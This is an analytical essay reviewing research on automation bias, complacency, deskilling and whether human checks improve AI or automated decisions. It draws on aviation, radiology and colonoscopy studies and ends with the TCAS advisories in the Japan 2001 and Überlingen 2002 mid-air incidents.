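In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with accurate gauges, and gave some of them a computer aid. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, students followed it 65% of the time. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found similar results with airline pilots in 1998. Pilots who received a false engine-fire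 message shut down a healthy engine, and many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared.

Neglecting the gauges can explain an error of omission, but it explains an error of commission less completely, since an operator can look at the right gauge and still side with the machine. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, nevertheless argued that complacency and bias overlap and that attention plays a central part in both. On this view, a pilot may look at a normal engine temperature without registering that it contradicts the fire warning. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that both problems affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

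Other researchers focus more on how people decide. They describe people as "cognitive misers" who save effort by accepting the machine's answer. If this is right, requiring operators to make their own judgement before they see the machine's answer will help more than making the gauges easier to see.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a more basic objection around 2000. An operator with several tasks has to divide attention between them and cannot reasonably watch a reliable machine all the time. If each glance at the gauges lowers performance on other tasks by 1 unit, and one glance in 100 reveals a failure, glancing is worthwhile only if catching a failure is worth more than 100 units. To prove complacency, a researcher therefore has to show that the operator looked less often than would have been best, not just that the operator missed failures.

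Their objection applies to the Parasuraman experiments, in which the instructions favoured the other two tasks, but it does not explain the whole result. Participants whose software consistently missed 7 faults per block had more reason to look than those whose software missed 4.5 on average, yet they detected fewer. They seem to have formed an impression of the machine early and stopped revising that impression, as the researchers had predicted.

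### Alarms and silence

A detector that often misses hazards affects its operator differently from one that often raises false alarms. In *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (2004), Joachim Meyer distinguished two kinds of dependence: compliance, which is responding when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which is assuming that all is well when it does not. False alarms should reduce compliance as the operator learns that there is often no hazard when the alarm sounds, while misses should reduce reliance because they show that a hazard may be present without an alarm.

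Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, studied people flying simulated drones with an automatic alarm for system failures. In broad terms, people responded more slowly to the alarm when it often went off falsely. When it often missed failures, they watched the gauges themselves and did worse on their other tasks.

Compliance and reliance turned out to be only partly separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested 32 students in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Misses appeared to affect only reliance, but false alarms reduced both and did more harm to performance overall. An operator who hears repeated false alarms may conclude that the machine does nothing well. Unnecessary alarms may do less damage if the operator can understand them, as Lees and Lee found with drivers.

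When a hazard is rare, everyday experience leads people to trust a warning system's silence too much. With the delivery van's software at its middle threshold, the driver gets a false alarm about every 17 minutes, but the software misses a pedestrian only about once in 280 hours of driving. The driver will learn within a day to doubt the buzzer, but may go for months without any reason to doubt that the road is clear when it is silent.

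### Doctors, chatbots and AI advice

The experiments of the 1990s used simple gauges that participants could check at a glance, but medical images are harder to check. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The suggested grade was correct for the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

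| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the five very experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade to more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. Their figure is the least certain because the group was so small. The researchers chose the suggestions, so the result does not depend on how good AI was in 2023. A more accurate system would mislead radiologists less often, but it would also give them fewer chances to learn that it can be wrong.

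Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 mostly recent experimental studies with 19,774 participants. In their account, automation bias depends on the person's expertise, their understanding of AI and the difficulty of checking the answer, as well as on trust and attention. An earlier review they cite found automation bias even in people with a single task, when checking placed a heavy load on them. This limits how far the reassuring single-task result of 1993 applies. A radiologist with nothing else to do may still accept a wrong grade because checking it means working through the whole image again.

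Designers often try to reduce automation bias by having the AI explain its output. In their review, Romeo and Conti found that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but are often not enough to improve their decisions. Very technical explanations can reinforce misplaced trust, and so can very simple ones, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Getting users to verify the answer showed more promise. The review covers only peer-reviewed journal articles that deal with bias or over-reliance, so it can show what influences automation bias but not how common it is among people who use AI at work.

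Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, extended Bainbridge's argument to learned software. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, listed five ironies. Her claim that AI is still not very intelligent rested partly on the ChatGPT of early 2023 and has aged. The other four concern the people who use it, and better AI could make them more severe:

- The more intelligent and adaptive the AI, the less people can understand it. Learned software has no rules for a user to inspect, and an update can make what the user has learned about it out of date.
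- The more capable the AI, the worse people become at compensating for its weaknesses.
- The more intelligent the AI, the harder it is to discover its limits and biases, and so to know when to use it.
- The more naturally the AI communicates, the harder it is to judge whether to trust it.

People who realise that they have lost track of a situation usually compensate by slowing down and looking for more information. But they often don't realise, and the loss of this compensation matters most for supervision. In a meta-analysis of 37 studies, Endsley found that people's estimates of their own situation awareness correlated very poorly with their actual awareness. A survey of Tesla drivers that she cites shows how perceived and actual awareness can differ, since 46% believed that the car's Autopilot improved their awareness and 45% reported that they had become more complacent.

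Endsley also describes how seeing an AI's answer changes the way a person checks it. The person tends to start from the answer and look for evidence for or against it, which can turn into looking mainly for evidence in its favour. An operator who looks at the evidence first avoids starting from the machine's answer, but loses some of the time the machine was supposed to save.

### Losing the skill

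An attentive operator may still have lost the ability to do the job unaided. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

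In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients examined without the AI. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The doctors had no AI output to depend on in these later examinations, so complacency in the usual sense cannot explain the drop. They may have become used to waiting for a marker on the screen and begun to search less actively.

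But the study was observational. It compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed over the winter could have contributed. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, against 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more hurried. With the AI switched on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it could also mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas. The study does not establish that three months of AI use causes skill loss, but it gives good reason to test for it with a control group of doctors who never use the AI.

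People who lose a skill can keep the authority to override a machine without being able to use it well. A doctor who can no longer find a growth unaided, for example, cannot tell when to overrule the software.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Endsley's "automation conundrum" is that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. She cites a count of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand the automation and work with it correctly. The count is not conclusive, because it leaves out flights on which automation prevented an accident.

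Christopher Wickens, one of the originators of the four-stage model, calls a similar idea the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explained in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance and reduces workload while the machine works, but makes matters worse when it fails.

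Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Linda Onnasch, of 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions from least to most automated and also by how well people did. They measured how closely the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
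|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.509 |
| Return to manual control | 9 | −.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.242 |

The correlations measure how consistently the results pointed in one direction, not how large the effects were. The researchers gave tied ranks to conditions that did not differ significantly, so an experiment with only two conditions could only produce a correlation of +1, 0 or −1. A correlation of −.337 therefore does not mean that performance fell by a third. Of the nine experiments on return to manual control, five found worse performance at higher degrees of automation, three found no relation and one found a weak correlation in the opposite direction.

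The results for situation awareness were just as mixed. Five experiments showed a loss, four showed no effect and two showed an improvement. The researchers also counted some errors of omission and commission as signs of lost awareness, which is reasonable but makes lost awareness less useful for explaining the same kind of error.

### The boundary at choosing an action

The researchers then looked at six experiments comparing machines that only gathered and analysed information with machines that also helped choose the action. The trade-off was much stronger here, with more automation correlating at +.68 with routine performance and −.90 with return to manual control. They concluded that operators become much more vulnerable to failure once the machine takes over some or all of the choice.

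The researchers explained this by what a person has to know to choose an action. A driver who sees only a box around a pedestrian still has to decide what to do, and so has to know about the lorry behind and the wet road, while a driver who sees the word "brake" can obey without knowing either. The driver who has been making the choices is therefore better prepared to choose when the display fails. The researchers doubted the popular advice that medium levels of automation are best, since each increase seemed to add some risk. They advised designers who worry about whether operators can take over to keep them involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

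This boundary differs from the one between advising and acting. A system that tells the driver to brake is only advising, and the driver keeps full authority, but the system has already made part of the choice. If the finding is right, an operator can lose the ability to take over without giving up any authority.

The evidence for the boundary is weaker than a correlation of −.90 suggests. The researchers looked for it after they had seen the results, and the correlations they published for each of the six experiments imply that only two measured return to manual control. Those two had correlations of −.816 and −1, and both came from the research circle of Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey. The idea is plausible, but other groups need to test it.

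### The nuclear control room

Most of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts in realistic simulations. Jamieson and Skraaning, who include this gap in their criticism of automation levels, reanalysed data from professional operators in a nuclear power plant simulator in *The absence of degree of automation trade-offs in complex work settings* (2019). The crews used a computerised procedure system to test the plant's pressure relief system. They worked manually and with three degrees of automation, and at one point a valve failed to close.

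Higher degrees of automation did not make the crews significantly worse at handling the failed valve, and their measured situation awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 that this was not a proper test, because the valve failed but the procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when an aid disappears or gives wrong advice, and an aid that still works should help a crew deal with a broken valve. They also pointed out that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine work and during failures. With eight crews in each arrangement of the conditions, the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

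They also objected to the measure of awareness, which was based on how important operators said various plant readings were in a given situation. An operator may know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open or closed, and only knowing its actual state is awareness of what is happening.

Their objection about the valve defeats the claim that the lumberjack effect is absent from control rooms. The study is still useful to designers, because plant equipment breaks down too, and more automated procedures did not obviously hurt crews when it did. The reply is weaker where it relies on the operators' own ratings, because Endsley found that people judge their own awareness badly. Those ratings showed a trend towards feeling more out of the loop at higher degrees of automation, and Wickens and colleagues thought they deserved more weight.

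In *The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation* (Tatasciore et al., 2020), students tracked ships in a simulated submarine control room. The lower degree of automation gathered and analysed information, and the higher one recommended decisions, so the comparison crossed the proposed boundary. The higher degree improved performance and reduced workload, without harming situation awareness or the return to manual control any more than the lower degree did. Unlike the nuclear study, this experiment made the support fail, either by removing it or by having it give wrong advice. The result weakens the case for a sharp boundary, but the participants were again students, so it doesn't show what professionals would do.

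Wickens and colleagues themselves regard it as an open question whether the effect carries over to complex workplaces. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, consider it open for generative AI too. They argue that such systems automate all four stages at once for nearly a billion untrained people, who can use them for almost anything, whereas they describe earlier research as confined to trained operators in bounded tasks. But most of those operators were students who had just learned a laboratory task, so researchers have little direct evidence about professionals with years of practice either.

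## Does a person checking the machine's reading improve it?

Organisations that keep a human in the loop usually expect the person and the machine to catch each other's errors. If they are right, the pair should do better than either alone. If the pair did worse than the machine alone, the human check would reduce accuracy, and the organisation would need another reason to keep it, such as a legal duty.

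Many studies test only half of this expectation, by comparing people who have the machine's help with people who don't. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the pair. It covers 106 experiments from 74 papers, which gave 370 comparisons. To put different tasks on one scale, it uses Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores measured in standard deviations.

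| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The AI helped people a good deal, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. So a hospital that finds its doctors diagnose better with software still doesn't know whether the doctors improve on what the software would do alone.

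In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks. People working alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, and with the AI they reached 69%, which was still 4 points below the AI alone. On pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either did alone. If the person and the AI made errors independently, at least one of them was right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds, and those are the highest scores possible from choosing between their answers. People came within about 5 points of that limit on the birds but fell about 19 points short on the reviews.

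The results varied widely between experiments, so −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular workplace. The baseline is also slightly too high, because picking the better of two measured scores favours whichever had good luck. Even so, pairs in which the person was the better partner gained. The effect also depended on the task. Pairs did worse than the better partner alone when they had to choose between fixed options (−0.27), as someone checking a detection does, and may have done better when they wrote or drew something (+0.19, not clearly different from zero).

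All these experiments predate mid-2023. Unless people get better at using AI as it improves, more tasks will move from the third row of the table to the fourth, where giving a person the final say lowers accuracy.

### Did the experiments give people a chance to learn?

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and argued that most of the experiments had put participants at a disadvantage. In a typical experiment, people judged about 30 cases in a single session, had no practice and never learned which of their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with outcome feedback, meaning people saw the correct answer after each case.

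With feedback, pairs beat the better partner by an average of 0.12, and without it they fell short by 0.17. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. Berger and colleagues estimate the difference between studies with and without feedback at 0.34 (95% credible interval −0.01 to 0.69) and call the evidence tentative. No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in some other way that helped. Adjusting for each of the other known study characteristics, one at a time, did not reverse the pattern.

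In the three studies for which the researchers had data on every trial, people gradually came to agree with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from. This learning reduces the loss in the last row of the table, but a person who has learned to defer to a better AI brings the pair only up to the AI's own level. To do better, the person has to learn which cases the AI gets wrong.

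### Radiologists and an AI's probabilities

Radiologists have years of training and usually have information about a patient that image-reading software lacks. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's probability for each possible condition, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). The AI was trained on 224,316 X-rays and based its probabilities only on the image.

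The researchers ran three versions of the experiment, because a radiologist who reads the same X-ray twice may remember it. In the first, each radiologist read X-rays from a different set of 15 patients under each of the four conditions. In the second, radiologists read X-rays from the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings for any patient. In the third, they read X-rays from 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it. To create an answer key, the researchers averaged the probabilities given by five experienced chest radiologists and counted a medical condition as present if the average was above 50%.

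The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its probabilities did not improve their diagnoses on average, even though they moved their own estimates towards the AI's. Their diagnoses improved when the AI was very confident and got worse when it was uncertain. Seeing the probabilities also helped radiologists who were unsure and made those who were already confident less accurate.

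The clinical history did improve their diagnoses. For example, a cloudy patch on an X-ray can be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely. Some of the improvement may be an artefact, because the five experts who produced the answer key had also read the history, and people who read the same notes tend to agree. Still, the result supports the usual argument for keeping a doctor involved, that the doctor has information the software lacks.

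To find out what went wrong with the AI's probabilities, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who weighs evidence correctly. They worked in log odds, where separate pieces of evidence add up:

final log odds = b × (weight of the AI's evidence) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own evidence)

Someone who correctly combines the AI's evidence with their own has b and d both equal to 1, and counts only what the AI adds to their own evidence. The radiologists' b was smaller than their d, so they gave the AI too little weight compared with themselves, which the paper calls automation neglect. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports automation neglect in a separate experiment, in which the AI gave a qualitative recommendation without an exact probability.

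Automation neglect can coexist with its apparent opposite, the automation bias that Dratsch and colleagues found when they gave radiologists wrong grades for mammograms. A radiologist can give the AI too little weight across all cases and still give it too much in the cases where it is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that underweighting alone cannot make an AI harmful, because it only loses part of the benefit. The harm comes from radiologists treating the AI's opinion and their own as independent.

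They then calculated whether the AI alone, the radiologist alone or the radiologist with the AI should diagnose each case, given the AI's prediction, the cost of errors and the cost of the radiologist's time. For most cases, the best choice was either the AI alone or the radiologist alone. Radiologists took about as long with the AI as without it, so they saved no time to make up for the errors. If they had combined the evidence correctly, the radiologist with the AI would have been the best choice for many more cases.

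This plan uses the AI to sort cases rather than to advise a reader, so nobody has to merge two opinions about the same patient. Evidence about one use does not settle the other, and far less evidence exists for sorting. Vaccaro and colleagues found only 3 experiments that divided the work between person and AI in advance, and the average gain of 0.22 in those experiments could easily be chance. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested an arrangement between advising and sorting, in which doubtful AI predictions were withheld from clinicians. This reduced the harm overall but increased misses, even though the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold, which no working hospital could do.

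The best division of cases in the radiology experiment also depends on the AI tested. An AI that could read both the image and the doctor's notes would reduce the radiologists' advantage, so the best division would probably give it more cases.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A second opinion, like the van's second camera frame, is strong evidence only if its errors are independent of the first opinion's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 1 patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones. One flag raises the chance of disease to 6.5%, and a second, independent flag raises it to 83.1%.

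If a doctor and an AI read the same scan, the AI might agree with 85% of the doctor's correct flags and 50% of the mistaken ones. When both flag a scan, the chance that the flag is correct is then only about 11%, but a doctor who took the second flag for independent confirmation would put it at 83%.

This mistake is called correlation neglect, and Amin and colleagues modeled its effects as AI improves. In the model, a person and a machine both estimate an unknown quantity, such as the size of a growth. Each averages some clues from a large pool of equally good ones, and some clues are in both sets. The overlap, λ, is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. An estimate's precision, 1 divided by the variance of its error, is proportional to the number of clues it averages.

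Write P for the precision of what anyone would know before looking, H for that of the person's clues and A for that of the machine's. The expected squared error is 1/(P + H) for the person alone and 1/(P + A) for the machine alone. For a person who sees the machine's estimate and treats it as independent, it is:

1/T + 2λA/T², where T = P + H + A

The first term is the error the pair would have if the clues really were separate, and the second is the penalty for overlap.

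Suppose a radiologist has 10 clues, prior knowledge is worth another 10, and the radiologist has two-thirds of the machine's clues. In the table, an error of 1 is the error from guessing with prior knowledge alone.

| Machine's clues | Radiologist alone | Machine alone | Radiologist who treats the machine as independent | Radiologist who allows for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.510 | 0.491 |
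| 9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 |
| 12 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.469 | 0.438 |

The neglectful radiologist does slightly worse with the 3-clue machine than with no machine. With the 9-clue machine, the two together are more accurate than either alone. With the 12-clue machine, they are still more accurate than the radiologist alone, but less accurate than the machine alone. In this example, the machine starts to help at about 7 clues, and the human check starts to reduce accuracy at about 11. The radiologist has 10 clues, so the machine has to be somewhat better than the person before it should work alone.

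These thresholds depend on the overlap. If the person has less than half of the machine's clues, even a weak machine helps. With the precisions in the example, once the overlap exceeds three-quarters, the pair never does better than the more precise partner alone, whether that is the person or the machine.

The last column shows the results when the person weighs the evidence correctly. That radiologist does better than every other reader in the table, including the 12-clue machine. A person who knows how the two sets of evidence overlap can never do worse by seeing the machine's estimate, because they can always ignore it. They also improve on the machine, however good it is, as long as they have a clue that it lacks. If the machine had all 10 of the radiologist's clues, even perfect weighing would not improve on its estimate.

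Correlation neglect can lead a radiologist to give too much weight to the machine's estimate or to their own reading, depending on the machine. With the 3-clue machine, a radiologist who neglects the correlation gives the machine's estimate 13% of the total weight, when about 6% would be right. With the 12-clue machine, they give its estimate the correct weight, 37.5%, but give their own reading 31% when 19% would be right. Training people to be more sceptical of the machine would therefore help with the 3-clue machine but make matters worse with the 12-clue machine.

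Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. This conclusion depends largely on the second condition, and their model cannot be used to predict whether it will hold. The overlap between the person's information and the machine's may also change. It stays roughly constant while newer machines draw on the same pool of information, but it could fall if a machine gains a new sensor or a person starts looking where the machine does not. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training AI to predict what people miss, even though most benchmarks reward accuracy on all cases equally.

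The model also measures only average error and treats the machine's precision as fixed. But the van's camera is less precise in low winter sun, so the driver's check could be most useful on those mornings.

### Do explanations help?

Romeo and Conti found in their review that explanations of an AI's output often fail to improve people's decisions. Software can explain an answer by highlighting the parts of an image that influenced it, showing similar past cases or describing what would have changed it. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* ("XAI" stands for explainable AI), combined 33 studies of such explanations. All 33 used classification tasks and tested each kind of support on a separate group of participants.

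People who received an AI's answer with an explanation did better than people with no support by 0.52 standard deviations. Most of that gain came from the answer, since they did better than people who saw only the answer by just 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explanations would outperform about 54% of those who saw only the answer.

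Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based on factors such as how the researchers assigned people to groups and whether they reported all their results.

| Risk of bias | Extra benefit of explanations |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05, not statistically significant |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

Without the high-risk studies, the overall benefit fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues had also found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence changed how well human-AI pairs did.

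These explanations may have needed feedback to be useful. In the experiments with explanations that Berger and colleagues analysed, pairs fell short of the better partner by 0.31 when participants got no feedback. With feedback, pairs tended to beat the better partner, by 0.30, but only 24 of the 370 comparisons combined explanations with feedback, and the interval for that estimate includes zero. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. A plausible reading is that an explanation gives people a pattern to look for, such as the software highlighting the edge of the image when it is about to be wrong, but they can learn what the pattern means only if they see the correct answers. Haag's analysis could not test this fully because it left out studies that gave explanations after a task to help people with the next one.

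Explanations alone are unlikely to make the human check much more accurate. They may still be worth having for other reasons, for instance when a patient wants to challenge a diagnosis.

### What makes a check worth having

A check adds most when the person has evidence that the machine lacks. A van driver gets such evidence by looking through the windscreen, but very little by watching the camera image on the screen. For the same reason, someone checking the software's reading of an image in a hospital should gain more from the patient's history, and perhaps from talking to the patient, than from a closer look at the same image.

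Gathering this kind of evidence takes time. A driver with one second to react to a buzzer cannot do it, and neither can a radiologist whose employer has doubled the workload because the AI is supposed to save time. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment took about as long with the AI as without it, so a manager who counts on faster reading may be cutting the time radiologists need to make their check useful.

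A checker has to be good enough at the task to have a reading worth adding, and good enough at judging the machine to know when to prefer their own. The people who looked for fake hotel reviews probably lacked both skills. A checker who is less accurate than the machine can still help, as the last column of the clue table shows, but only by giving their own opinion less weight than most people tend to.

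A formula could weigh the two judgements instead. Berger and colleagues note that gains are well documented when researchers collect independent judgements from people and AI and combine them statistically. The person then contributes evidence but no longer has the authority to decide. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that people might report their beliefs strategically if an algorithm made the final decision. A radiologist, for example, could exaggerate so that their judgement counted for more. The formula also needs records of how the person and the machine perform on the same cases. Amin and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg that, except under restrictive conditions, no method of combining the two can reliably beat both without such joint information.

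Feedback is often the hardest requirement to meet. Most conditions visible on a chest X-ray have no definitive test, and doctors order the tests that do exist mainly for patients they already suspect are ill. If the software and the radiologist both wrongly clear a patient, the radiologist may never find out. A hospital could mix old scans with known outcomes into the daily queue and show radiologists the answers afterwards. If the radiologists read some of those scans without the software, the hospital could also compare the scores of radiologists alone, the software alone and the two together to see whether the human check improves on the software.

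## When should an operator have to follow the machine's advice?

A radiologist who rejects the software's reading of a scan affects one patient's diagnosis, but an airline crew that rejects a collision advisory may also undermine the efforts of the other aircraft's crew, who are following matching advice. International rules therefore leave pilots very little choice about following such an advisory, even when an air traffic controller is telling them to do the opposite. The rules became this strict only after a collision in 2002 that killed 71 people. The equipment is designed not to give this advice close to the ground, and in January 2025 an airliner and a helicopter collided near Washington at a height where it gives none.

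### How TCAS works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, is a last defence for when controllers fail to keep aircraft apart. It relies on transponders, the radios that answer radar queries and report an aircraft's altitude. TCAS II, the version in airliners, queries all the transponders around it every second, according to the *ACAS Bulletin* (2002), a safety publication of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. The delay before each reply gives the distance to the other aircraft, and successive replies give its closing speed and its rate of climb or descent.

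The software divides distance by closing speed to estimate the time left until the closest approach. Two jets flying head-on, each at 450 knots, close by one nautical mile every four seconds, so at 12 miles they have 48 seconds left. Two jets half a mile apart and closing at 20 knots have 90 seconds by the same calculation, although a slight turn by either could bring them together much sooner. The software therefore also uses a minimum distance, and it checks the difference in height before alerting the crew.

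TCAS can give pilots two kinds of advisory. A traffic advisory, the spoken words "Traffic, traffic", prompts them to look for another aircraft and nominally comes 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach, according to the *ACAS II Bulletin* (2016). A resolution advisory gives an instruction, such as "Climb, climb", and nominally comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. It covers only vertical movement, because TCAS measures the other aircraft's direction too coarsely to recommend a turn.

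If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units coordinate their resolution advisories by radio. Once one unit has selected a climb, the other has to select a descent. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the unit with the higher transponder address reverses its selection.

In most airliners, the pilot manually flies the manoeuvre that a resolution advisory calls for. The advisory is therefore only level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the machine suggests one action. The rules determine how much authority the pilot has to reject it.

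### Japan, January 2001

On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets, a Boeing 747 climbing out of Tokyo and a DC-10, approached each other at about 37,000 feet with a total of 677 people on board. About 45 seconds before they passed each other, a trainee controller meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but used the 747's call sign, and the 747's crew began to descend.

About eight seconds later, TCAS told the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The DC-10's crew obeyed, but the 747's captain kept descending as the controller had instructed. About 20 seconds before the planes were closest, TCAS told the DC-10 to descend faster, while the 747 was also descending.

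EUROCONTROL describes what is evidently the same event without naming the airline. In its account, the 747's pilot could see the DC-10, and the airline's procedures put visual avoidance above resolution advisories. The DC-10's pilot saw the 747 at the same height and stopped descending, and the 747's pilot dived at the last second. The sudden manoeuvre injured about 100 people. The first reports put the gap between the aircraft at 10 metres, but Japanese investigators later estimated it at about 135 metres.

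### Überlingen, July 2002

Seventeen months later, a DHL Boeing 757 freighter and a Russian Tupolev Tu-154M carrying mostly schoolchildren were both at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, controlled from Zurich. One controller was handling all the traffic while a colleague rested, and some of his equipment was unavailable because of maintenance work. The BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the last minutes, with times in UTC.

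| Time | Seconds to collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:33:03 | 149 | The Tupolev's crew start discussing an aircraft at their own height on the TCAS display |
| 21:34:42 | 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both crews descend |
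| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew report a TCAS descent to the controller |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide just below 35,000 feet, killing everyone on board |

The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS resolution advisory was to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller did not know that either aircraft had received an advisory, and in his second call he also misstated where the other aircraft was.

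Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, lists two immediate causes from the BFU's findings: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew flew against their TCAS advisory. The BFU also blamed night-time understaffing that had been tolerated for years, and international TCAS rules that were incomplete and partly contradictory. Johnson thought the BFU had paid too little attention to how the air navigation service assessed the risks of the maintenance work. Following the advisory would probably have prevented the collision, but several other safeguards had already failed by then.

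### The case for the controller

The Tupolev's crew had written support for following the controller. Flight International reported that the Tu-154M flight manual, the Russian regulations and the TCAS manufacturer's own guidance all put the controller's instructions above a resolution advisory. But the BFU took the view that following such an advisory is the only response the system allows.

Frank Fischer, the president of an advisory group on air navigation, defended controller priority in a letter to the magazine after the collision. He argued that the procedures of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, gave precedence to the controller. He said collision avoidance equipment was meant for places without air traffic control and for failures such as a dead radio. He wrote that a controller has complete information on the traffic in a sector, while a pilot has only part of it. He blamed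 the accident wholly on air traffic control, not on the pilots.

His point about the wider view has some merit, because a large manoeuvre can create a new conflict. In one event that EUROCONTROL describes, a propeller airliner descended so far to avoid a Boeing 737 that it came into conflict with a third aircraft 2,000 feet below its original level. But it had to descend that far only because the 737's crew obeyed the controller and ignored their own advisory to climb.

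In the last half-minute, the controller also has worse information than TCAS. Radar displays of the time updated every 4 to 10 seconds and showed altitude in steps of 100 feet, and the altitude shown for a climbing or descending aircraft could lag by as much as 500 feet. TCAS updated every second and could receive altitude in steps of 25 feet. The controller also has to notice the conflict, work out a solution and give the instruction over a radio channel that may be busy, whereas TCAS calculates a manoeuvre and presents it to the crew in less than a second.

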